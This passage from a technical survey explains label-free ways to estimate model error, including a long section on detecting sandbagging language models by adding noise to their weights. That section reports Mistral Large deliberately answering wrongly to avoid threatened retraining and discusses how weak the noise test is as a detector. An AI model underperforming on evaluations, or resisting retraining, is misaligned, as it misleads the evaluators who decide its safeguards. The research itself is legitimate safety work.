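The disagreement is still 0.32, because it depends only on the votes. Miscalibration can also make the estimate too high. If 95% of the images were cats, the error would be 0.23, but the estimate would still be 0.32.

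The equality holds on average over a collection of images, not for each image. In the calibrated example, a random member misclassifies an image of a cat 20% of the time and an image of a dog 80% of the time, but two members disagree 32% of the time about either image. On real images, too, disagreement exceeds error in many cases and falls short of it in many others, and the differences roughly cancel.

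Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed a particular measure of the ensemble's calibration error. This limit is loose, since for networks with different starting parameters the measure was 0.098 and the actual gap was 0.030. The theory also does not explain why a single pair of networks gives such a good estimate, because it concerns the average over all possible pairs. An ensemble of two networks is badly calibrated, since the share voting for any class can only be 0, 50% or 100%. In practice, disagreement varied little from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

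### The circularity objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, prove the same result in a few lines and argue that it is less informative than it seems. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities imply. The theorem therefore means that if those probabilities are right, the error rate calculated from them is right too. A single calibrated network would work just as well, because its probabilities also imply an error rate. The practical reason to train a second network is that ensembles tend to be better calibrated than single networks, which are usually overconfident.

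Using the theorem on new data requires knowing that the ensemble is calibrated on that data, and anyone with the labels to check this can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the final version of their paper, after seeing a draft of the criticism. They suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when new data resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and ran them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken photographs of the same ten kinds of object from another collection. They started with the images on which the networks agreed most and gradually included more disputed ones. On both datasets, all three of their measures of calibration error rose as disagreement increased, and calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10. The estimate assumes good calibration,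 and that assumption was therefore weakest on the images where a user would most need the estimate.

In the same experiment, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as calibration worsened, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement therefore tracked error better than the calibration theory can explain. It may be a useful sign that some images are harder than others, even when its estimate of the error is inaccurate.

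Jiang and colleagues had already found that the equality sometimes holds despite a large change in the data. They trained networks on one style of image and tested them on the others, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks first trained on a large general collection of photographs, error and disagreement were roughly equal in nine of the twelve changes of style. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. A user without labels could not have reliably told these three from the other nine.

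### A critic that disagrees as much as possible

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested four other label-free estimates of error on 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs and medical slides. All four use a network's confidence instead of disagreement between seeds, but they too can fail when confidence no longer matches accuracy on new data. For ordinarily trained networks, the estimates were off by 7 to 11 percentage points on average and understated the error in 70% to 88% of cases. The gap grew with the true error, so the estimates were most optimistic when the data had changed most.

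The researchers' remedy is to calculate an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess:

1. Measure the model's error on old data, for which labels exist.
2. Train a second classifier, the critic, to give the same answers as the model on the old data and different answers on as much of the new data as possible. The critic is a simple linear classifier that takes the model's internal features, or its final scores for each class, as input.
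3. Subtract the critic's rate of disagreement with the model on old data from its rate on new data. The result is the disagreement discrepancy.
4. Add the discrepancy to the model's error on old data, plus a margin for chance variation in the samples.

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of the old images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the old images and 28% of the new ones. The discrepancy is 25 points, so the upper limit on the model's error on the new images is 30% before adding the margin. With 10,000 images of each kind and a 1% risk of being misled by chance, the margin is about 3.4 points. With 68 new images, as in some of the tests, it is about 19 points.

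An error is a disagreement with the truth, so the rise in the model's error from old data to new is the discrepancy between the model and the true labels. If the critic's discrepancy is at least that large, the calculation gives a valid limit. The critic is in effect an alternative version of the truth that fits the old data. If no simple alternative would make the model wrong about many of the new images, the model is probably right about most of them.

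The method thus assumes that, from old data to new, the model's disagreement with the true labels grows no more than its disagreement with the critic. This is plausible because the critic, unlike the true labels, was trained to disagree with the model. But apart from chance variation, the assumption is equivalent to the limit itself, so it cannot be checked without labels either. Its advantage is that people can reason about when it is likely to fail.

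| Method, for networks with ordinary training | Average distance from the true error | Cases where the true error was no higher than the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Confidence with optimal transport | 6.9 points | 26% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
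| Critic using final scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic using final scores, no margin | 8.3 points | 76% |

The true error almost never exceeded the critic's limit, but the limit was loose. A model with a true error of 20% would typically get a limit of about 35% from the version that uses final scores. Such a limit helps in deciding whether a model is safe to use, but is much less useful for comparing two similar models. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried making the confidence-based estimates more cautious by scaling or shifting them. The adjusted estimates still fell short of the intended reliability on new datasets, and their average error was larger than the critic's.

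The researchers identified one likely failure in advance. Some training methods deliberately make a network represent old and new data similarly, which makes it hard for a critic to agree on the old data and disagree on the new. For networks trained this way, the limit from the final scores held in only 75% of cases. The four confidence-based estimates did worse, at 2% to 18%.

Like other label-free checks, the critic also misses a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs themselves stay the same.

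### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Training a large language model twice from scratch is usually too expensive. Developers can instead fine-tune several copies of one pre-trained model, but the copies start with the same parameters and change only a little, so they may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar data.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) measured how much this matters for a method that uses both old labels and disagreement. If researchers plot many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, the points often form a straight line after a standard rescaling. The rates at which pairs of models agree often fall on the same line. A developer can therefore use agreement to find the line without new labels, then use the line to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its known accuracy on old data. For example, if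 pairs of models agree on 90% of old cases and 78% of new ones, a model that was correct on 90% of old cases should be correct on 78% of new ones.

The method fails if the copies agree too much on new data, because the estimated accuracy then hardly falls. The researchers compared three ways of making the copies differ: giving the final layer random starting values, shuffling the training examples, and training each copy on a different random 10% of the examples. The table gives the average percentage error of the resulting performance estimates. The image column uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, and the others use the small language models GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M.

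| What differed between the copies | Corrupted photographs | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Relations between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer's starting values | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of training examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of training examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The source of randomness had made little difference for networks trained from scratch, but for fine-tuned copies, only starting each one with a different random final layer reliably produced enough variety. That option suits tasks such as classification, for which developers add a new final layer, but not a chatbot that writes its answers with its existing output layer. Combining models that different developers had pre-trained on different text also worked well on language tasks.

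Calibration also affects this method. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) compared 19 image models on corrupted photographs and found that the straight-line relations disappeared as calibration error increased. It also tested measures that compare the models' full probabilities instead of only their top choices, so that two models that both favour "cat", one at 99% and the other at 20%, no longer count as agreeing. The best of these measures gave better estimates than comparing top choices in 17 of 22 cases where the straight-line relation was strong. Over all the corruptions of CIFAR-10, including those where the relation was weak, comparing top choices gave a lower median error (8.1% against 10.2%).

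### Noise inside a language model

A common way to check whether a particular answer from a language model is wrong is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. One version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Like majority voting, semantic entropy misses errors that all the samples share, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that it then rates the wrong answer as reliable.

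Resampling changes which words the model happens to pick but leaves the model itself alone. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, perturb the model as well:

1. For each answer, the program draws a list of small random numbers, for example between 0 and 0.07.
2. As the model writes, the program adds these numbers to its internal signals in roughly the top third of its layers. This has much the same effect as altering some of the model's parameters. The numbers stay the same throughout the answer, so each answer comes from one perturbed variant.
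3. The model picks words at random as usual, at a temperature of 0.5.
4. After ten answers, the program calculates their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers that give each result. Ten identical results have an entropy of 0, and a split of eight to two has an entropy of 0.50.
5. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the most common answer as probably wrong.

The researchers compared this with ordinary resampling, which also used ten answers per question. Each cell shows two AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones, the first without noise and the second with it.

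| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common sense (CSQA) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
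| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise improved the average AUROC by 0.046 in mathematics, 0.020 in common sense and 0.011 in general knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first two tasks benefit more because the effects of the noise can build up over the model's several reasoning steps. The noise did not make the answers less accurate. With Llama-2-7B on mathematics, the most common answer was right 23.6% of the time without noise and 24.1% with it.

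The comparison somewhat favours the noise method, because the researchers chose the amount of noise using separate questions with known answers but kept the temperature at 0.5. When they varied the temperature for Llama-2-7B on mathematics, the AUROC without noise stopped improving between 0.8 and 1.0, but adding noise at 0.8 still raised it. So the noise does more than make the answers more random, though raising the temperature alone might produce part of the gain in the table.

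Other researchers perturb different parts of the model. *TokUR* (2025) adds structured noise to the weights to estimate uncertainty token by token in reasoning answers. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, switch off attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. The model first writes one answer in the normal way. The program then runs that answer through 40 variants, each with about 15% of the heads in one layer switched off at random, and calculates for each token

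fragility = entropy of the variants' average probabilities − average entropy of each variant's probabilities

If one variant gives "garden" 90% and "bedroom" 10%, and another gives the reverse, their average is 50% each, with an entropy of 0.69. Each variant's own entropy is 0.33, so the fragility is 0.37. If both variants give 50% to each word, the fragility is zero. The score therefore distinguishes disagreement between variants from uncertainty they share. Its main version also gives less weight to disagreement between words with similar meanings.

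Kim, Ji and colleagues predicted that the method would work when the answer is in a text supplied with the question, because the heads must carry the answer from that text. They predicted it would fail when the model has to recall a fact from training. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of questions with supplied texts, the score matched or beat ten-sample semantic entropy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set. For recalled facts, the score was no better than the model's plain confidence and usually worse.

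The method was most useful for answers the model was confident in. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers took the more confident half of the answers and used either fragility or ordinary entropy to choose half of those to discard. The table shows the share of wrong answers among those that remained.

| Questions | All confident answers | After discarding by fragility | After discarding by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
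| Short stories (BabiQA) | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| Conversations about a text (CoQA) | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| Recalled facts (TriviaQA) | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

These gains require leaving three quarters of the questions unanswered. Adding fragility to confidence and entropy did not improve the ranking of all the answers overall. Fragility clearly failed for Llama-2-7B on the short stories. Switching off heads barely changed the model's output, so right and wrong answers both had a fragility near zero, although the model's plain confidence still helped to tell them apart.

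Compared with semantic entropy, which relies on resampling, masking took 27% less time on the conversations, which have long texts, but 15% more on another set with shorter texts.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of measuring uncertainty on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The two best methods overall draw several answers and measure how similar they are, though the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Such resampling also works on hosted models, whereas adding noise or switching off attention heads requires access to the model's internals.

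Users who cannot alter a model can also use a different model to check its answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that this works between models of the same size from different families, but the checking model needs to be the better judge of the question. On general-knowledge questions where the checker was only one percentage point more accurate than the model it checked, one version of the disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance.

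## Noise added to a language model's weights to find withheld ability

Besides flagging wrong answers, adding random noise to a language model's weights may show that the model can do more than its test scores suggest. A model is sandbagging when it underperforms on a test on purpose. The developer may want it to do so, for example to avoid regulation, or the model may do so for its own purposes. Companies and governments test new models for dangerous abilities and base their safeguards partly on the results, so a sandbagging model could reach the public with too few safeguards.

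This check uses questions with known answers, unlike the checks in earlier sections. The answer key can be used to score the model's answers, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done better.

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) assume that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already showing its true ability, because random changes to a working system mostly damage it. They also assume that noise will sometimes break whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform while leaving much of its ability intact.

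Suppose a certain amount of noise leaves a model's ability to answer a question intact 80% of the time, and the mechanism that withholds the answer intact 50% of the time. An honest model that answered everything correctly before the noise falls to 80% correct. If the two kinds of damage are independent, a model that withheld every answer rises from zero to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. But if the withholding mechanism survives 95% of the time, the score rises only to 4%, which would be easy to miss. The method therefore depends on the mechanism being more fragile than the ability.

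### The improvement ratio

The test has six steps:

1. Give the unperturbed model a set of questions and record its score, b.
2. For every parameter, draw a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and add it to the parameter.
3. Give this perturbed variant the same questions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every σ from 0.0001 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, which makes 100 strengths of noise. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent.
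5. Repeat the whole series with five random seeds, for a total of 500 variants.
6. Take the best score of any variant, m, and calculate

improvement ratio = m / b

If the unperturbed model scores 40% and the best variant 60%, the ratio is 1.5.

Tice and colleagues needed models whose honesty they already knew. They told most of their models either to answer accurately or to underperform. Two others had already been trained to withhold an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and the researchers counted these as honest when the password was present. The table shows some of the results. The last two rows are single measurements, and the others are averages over repeated trials.

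| Model and questions | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science (AI2) | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B with a password, school mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 1.03 | 1.56 |
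| Mistral Large, 30 problems in school mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all 24 combinations of model and questions, the honest ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 and averaged 1.04. The sandbagging ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.29, with a median of about 1.8.

The instructions to underperform were longer than the ordinary ones, which might have affected the comparison. To check this, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B prompts that differed only in the highest percentage of answers it was allowed to get right. The model could score about 75%. Whenever the limit was below 70%, noise improved its score by more than 10%.

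Tice and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, based on small decision trees, to tell honest models from sandbagging ones by the ratio alone. They trained it on all but one of the models, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each model. Its accuracy was 96% with five seeds and 85% with one. The sandbagging was mostly of the same kind across models because it resulted from similar instructions, so the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier would recognise a model that underperforms for other reasons.

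### Mistral Large

Mistral Large is the most realistic case in the study, because nobody told it to underperform. The researchers asked it to do its best on the mathematics problems. But before each problem, they showed it a developers' note warning that if it scored above 5% in arithmetic, it would be retrained to remove its knowledge of the subject.

The model then solved about 67% of a set of 30 problems. Its score was about 30% lower than with a note that threatened consequences for doing badly. Before one wrong answer, it wrote in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly to stay below the threshold. Two of the perturbed variants solved all 30 problems, and neither mentioned the incentives in its reasoning.

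This behaviour was fragile. When the researchers deleted a phrase in the prompt reminding the model that its answers were being monitored, it went back to doing its best. Noise may have worked so well here partly because almost any change would have disrupted the behaviour.

### Taking the best of 500 scores

The improvement ratio uses the highest of many scores, so luck alone will usually push it above 1. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with an accuracy of 70%, and that noise has no effect on its ability but makes each variant's score an independent random draw. The standard deviation of a score is then

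√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The highest of 500 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about 70 + 3.04 × 4.6 = 84%, and the ratio will be 84/70 = 1.2, even though no variant is better than the original. The ratio would be 1.16 for the best of one seed's 100 scores.

More generally, for an accuracy p and n questions, the ratio expected from luck is about

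1 + 3.04 × √((1 − p) / (pn))

| Accuracy without noise | Ratio from luck, 100 questions | Ratio from luck, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.46 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.91 | 1.29 |

Luck inflates the ratio more when the original score is low, and sandbagging models have low scores by design. Comparing their ratios with those of honest models that score 70% or more therefore exaggerates the effect of noise.

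In practice, scores vary much less than this calculation assumes. All the variants come from one model and answer the same questions, many of which are so easy or so hard that small changes make no difference. Suppose the variants always get 60 of the 100 questions right, always get 20 wrong, and get the other 20 right half the time. The average is still 70%, but the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points, and the ratio expected from the best of 500 falls to about 1.10. Strong noise also damages the model, so many variants have no real chance of getting the best score. If only 50 have a real chance, the ratio falls to 1.07.

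The honest models' average of 1.04 is consistent with this. In four of the 24 combinations, their ratio was exactly 1.00, meaning that no variant beat the unperturbed model. That would be practically impossible if the variants' scores were independent draws around the unperturbed model's score.

Luck also probably doesn't explain the largest sandbagging ratios. Even if Mistral Large had made 500 independent attempts at the 30 problems, with a two-thirds chance of solving each one, the best attempt would typically have solved 27. The chance of at least one perfect score would have been about 1 in 400. The smallest ratios are harder to interpret because six of the 24 are below 1.46, the figure for a model that scores 30% on 100 questions, although that figure assumes fully independent scores.

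A low starting score can also make the ratio misleading on multiple-choice questions. A model that deliberately picks wrong answers can score far below 25%, the expected score from random guessing among four options. If it starts at 5% and noise reduces it to guessing, its score rises fivefold without revealing any ability to answer the questions. The ratio of 10.29 for Phi-3-medium implies a starting score below 10%, so part of that increase could have come from guessing. The rise would still suggest that something had been steering the model away from the right answers, but researchers need the final score as well as the ratio to know whether the model can still answer the questions after noise is added.

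Tice and colleagues found that the best score kept rising as they tried more random samples of noise, up to 100, at a single strength. Trying more samples may help them recover hidden ability, but the best score tends to rise with the number of samples even when the noised models are equally good. Choosing the best model on some of the questions and measuring its score on the rest would be a fairer test.

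Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, ran such a test on 18 ordinary language models. They made 300 noisy variants of each model, kept the 20 with the best scores on one set of school mathematics problems, and tested those 20 on a second set. On average, only a fifth of the selected variants still beat the original model, and some of those may have done so by chance.

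### Honest models that improve with noise

An honest model's score may rise for reasons other than luck. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise to Qwen2.5 models with σ = 0.001, a tenth of the maximum Tice and colleagues used. They made 500 variants of each model and counted how many did at least as well as the original. On school mathematics, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 64% for the largest (32 billion). On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

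These shares undermine the assumption that noise mostly harms an honest model. At this strength, it seems to do little harm to a large one. The shares do not show that the typical variant of a large model is much better than the original, because slightly more than half of the variants would match or beat the original if noise made no difference. Size alone does not make the test fail, since the honest ratios for Llama-3.1-70B were still low, between 1.00 and 1.05.

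Gan and Isola also used noise to improve models. They made 5,000 variants and kept the 50 that did best on 200 practice questions. These 50 then voted on the answers to new questions, so luck in choosing the variants did not inflate the results. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, report that the largest gain was on Countdown, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 10.8% to 63.6%. This ratio of 5.9 is higher than all but one of the sandbagging ratios.

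The comparison is not exact, because a vote among 50 variants can do better than any one of them. Dufour and colleagues found that, for strong models, voting over repeated answers from the original model did about as well. But Gan and Isola report that even the best variant alone often did substantially better than the original.

Gan and Isola argue that these models were not sandbagging, mainly because the method also substantially improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B. Its developers published the model's training data and methods, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform.

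Some of the gains from adding noise come from better formatting. Gan and Isola examined the results of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using a strict checker that rejected correct answers in the wrong format. Fixing the format accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the improvement, and turning wrong answers into right ones accounted for 12.3. Where only the format changed, the model could already solve the problems but its answers were marked wrong, which can happen without anyone intending the model to withhold ability.

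Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and gave each variant a fixed list of random numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, which they added to the model's scores for those tokens. Each variant slightly favoured some tokens throughout its answers. With the same selection and voting, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. Their mathematical analysis also indicates that small weight noise works mainly by shifting token scores. A rise in accuracy may therefore mean only that the variant's style of answering suits the test.

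Accuracy can also rise only because a model gives the most common answer more often. This happened on a set of chemistry questions, where altering the token scores gave higher accuracy than altering the weights (42.7% against 39.4%). When Dufour and colleagues counted each type of answer equally, altering the token scores gave lower accuracy (26.7% against 29.7%).

### The AI Security Institute's experiments

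The British government's AI Security Institute tried the noise test on models that its own researchers had built to underperform on some tasks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results. The team added the noise through small extra matrices attached to the model, as Tice and colleagues had in some experiments. They first confirmed that this version worked on models that had only been told to underperform, for which the ratio was typically about 2.

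The effect was much weaker in the two models the researchers had built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They could also test both models in a condition where the models did not withhold their ability.

| Tasks | Average improvement ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model underperformed by design | 1.094 | 0.116 |
| Model did not underperform by design | 1.038 | 0.076 |

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but smaller than either standard deviation, and the two sets of ratios overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them reliably. The average for honest performance was almost the same as in the study by Tice and colleagues, but the average for underperformance was lower than any of their 24 sandbagging ratios. One of their honest models, Llama-3-8B, reached 1.14 on school mathematics, so a ratio of 1.09 is not distinctive enough to identify sandbagging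 without an honest model for comparison, although Tice and colleagues had suggested that a rise would be.

The institute's researchers knew which tasks were affected when they ran these experiments. An evaluator who didn't know would have found the results even harder to interpret. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it repeats a whole evaluation for many noise strengths and seeds. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, describes it as "surprisingly computationally intensive" and unreliable. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports that noise was "surprisingly ineffective" in a related experiment that combined it with rounds of fine-tuning.

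To find out what the ratio was measuring, Taylor and colleagues then calculated how far each model's score on each task had fallen below that of the original Llama model. This shortfall had a correlation of 0.74 with the improvement ratio. The slope was similar whether or not the model was withholding its ability, so noise helped about as much with an accidental shortfall as with a deliberate one of the same size.

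One of the models, Oak, scored 80% on a set of reasoning problems, while the original Llama model scored 88%. The researchers had not intended Oak to underperform on these problems, and it scored the same in the condition that released its withheld ability. Its training had apparently made it slightly worse by accident. Noise still significantly improved its score.

Part of the correlation may be an artefact. The model's score without noise is subtracted from the original model's score to give the shortfall, and is also the denominator of the ratio, so a score that is low by chance increases both. Choosing the best variant can also inflate the ratio by chance, especially when scores are low. But these effects are the same for deliberate and accidental shortfalls, so they don't suggest that the test can distinguish the two.

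### Ability and intent

Random numbers contain no information about the questions. If a variant does much better than the original on questions that weren't used to choose it, and neither guessing nor a preference for common answers explains the gain, then the original model already had most of the ability needed to answer them, but the test failed to bring it out. Taylor and colleagues write that the method shows "where a model underperforms but not why". The cause could be an instruction to underperform, damage from fine-tuning or an answer in the wrong format, and the ratio does not distinguish between them.

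An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability can use the higher score, regardless of why the first score was lower. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that deliberate underperformance, unlike a formatting error, could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

Evidence of intent has to come from outside the noise test. For Mistral Large, it came from the model's written explanation for answering incorrectly and from its higher score when the developers' note rewarded good performance. The noise showed that the model could solve all 30 problems. If the noise had not raised the score, that would have been weak evidence of honesty, because a model whose underperformance is as robust to noise as its ability would give the same result.

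## What must hold for a divergence to signal a fault

Each of the seven checks relies on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the predictions alone. When an assumption was false, the result was misleading or had several possible explanations.

| Case | Reference prediction | Quantity compared | Assumption | What happened when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | The previous run | Change between runs | Forecasts that jump are less accurate | Jumps were only weakly related to error |
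| Probability forecasts | The forecaster's earlier probability | Average revision | The recorded probabilities contain no noise | Noise made a perfect reasoner seem to overreact |
| Hospital sepsis alert | The alert rate of earlier weeks | Share of patients flagged | Patients and their care stay similar | The rate more than doubled during COVID-19, and nobody established whether the alerts had become less accurate |
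| Hosted language models | Stored answers to the same prompts | Text or token probabilities | Changes in the answers matter to users | A switch of hardware supplier set off an alarm |
| Risk scores for people | Other, equally accurate models | Share of models giving the same verdict | The models make different mistakes | Two formulas typically agreed on 91% of prisoners, but both were probably wrong about 30% |
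| Image classifiers | A network trained with another random seed | Rate of disagreement | The ensemble is calibrated on the new images | Disagreement no longer matched error for three of twelve changes of image style |
| Language models with noisy weights | Perturbed variants | Best variant's score divided by the original score | Noise helps only models that withhold ability | Noise also raised the scores of honest models |

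### Why predictions alone are not enough

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 20 of 100 new applicants will default. If those 20 default and the other 80 repay, the model is right about everyone. If those 20 repay and 20 of the others default, it is wrong about 40 people. Everything the lender has seen so far, including the applications, the model and the records of past loans, is the same in both cases.

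Let x be the applications, f(x) the model's predictions and g(x) the reference predictions, which can come from an earlier model or any number of perturbed variants. A check is a rule C that takes x, f(x) and g(x) and either raises an alarm or does not. In the two worlds, x and f(x) are identical. g(x) is also identical, because the earlier models and the variants learned only from past records. C therefore gives the same result in both worlds, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the fault in the second.

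Randomizing the check does not help, because the probability of an alarm is still the same in both worlds. A check that detected the fault in the second world 90% of the time would also raise a false alarm in the first world 90% of the time. Knowing the overall default rate would not help either, because it is 20% in both worlds.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a similar result for panels of language-model judges that score answers. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If each answer's true quality were higher by some amount h, which can differ from answer to answer, and every judge's error on that answer were lower by the same h, all the scores would stay the same. The scores therefore cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, however many judges there are.

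Even someone who knows exactly how inputs and outcomes were related in the old data, and how common each input is in the new data, cannot in general calculate a model's accuracy on the new data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that this person can do so for an arbitrary model only if some assumption about the change also determines how likely each outcome is for each new input. Anyone who knew that could also construct the best possible model, so estimating a model's accuracy without labels is, in general, as hard as finding the best model.

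A small example shows how much the assumption matters. In a hospital's old data, half of the patients have an infection. A fever occurs in 90% of infected patients and 30% of the others. A model that predicts an infection whenever there is a fever is wrong about 20% of patients. Then the share of patients with a fever falls from 60% to 36%. There are at least two possible explanations:

- Infections have become rarer, falling from 50% to 10% of patients, but fever is as common as before among infected patients and among the others. The model now misses 1% of all patients and wrongly flags 27%, so its error rises to 28%.
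- Fewer patients have a fever, but a patient with or without one is as likely to be infected as before (75% and 12.5%). The model now misses 8% of all patients and wrongly flags 9%, so its error falls to 17%.

The inputs and predictions are the same in both cases, but the model has become worse in one and better in the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of change.

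They nevertheless devised a useful method, thresholded confidence, which Rosenfeld and Garg later compared with their own critic. If a model was right about 90% of the old cases, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded, say 0.7. If only 80% of the new cases exceed 0.7, it estimates an accuracy of 80%. In the researchers' tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they depend on the same threshold suiting the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that anyone who trusts such a method because it worked in past experiments implicitly assumes that whatever made it work will hold again.

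Logic sometimes provides an assumption that cannot fail. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of language models to judge opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error, whichever claim is true. The researchers prove that counting these cases gives the highest lower limit on shared error possible without labels. The count misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the test.

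### The reference must be sound

When two yes-or-no predictions differ, the less reliable source is the more likely culprit. If the current model is wrong in a share a of cases, the reference is wrong in a share r, and their errors are independent, then

probability that the current model is the wrong one = a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + r(1 − a))

If the current model is wrong 10% of the time and its prediction differs from the reference's, the probability that the current model is at fault is 92% when the reference is wrong 1% of the time, 50% when it is wrong 10% of the time, and 21% when it is wrong 30% of the time. In the last case, the reference is more likely to be at fault. Past versions and perturbed variants are usually about as accurate as the current model or slightly worse, so a single difference seldom shows which prediction to reject.

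The software that produces the reference can also fail unnoticed. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes errors on two websites that rank AI agents, including a grading program that had not run and a cost counted twice. In both cases, the output looked like an ordinary result.

Repeated readings can agree because of how researchers take them. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines 134 cases in which a language model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer when interrupted during its reasoning. The model had settled on that answer in only 25% of these cases. In 57% it had not yet reached a conclusion, and the other 19% were artefacts of the answer format.

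### The two predictions must not share the fault

The value of a comparison also depends on how often the two predictions fail together. Software engineers studied this question decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams independently write the same program and a vote among the versions determines the output. Some supporters also proposed testing the versions against one another, so that if two gave the same output, testers could assume it was correct without working out the right answer.

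Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already run on several million test cases.

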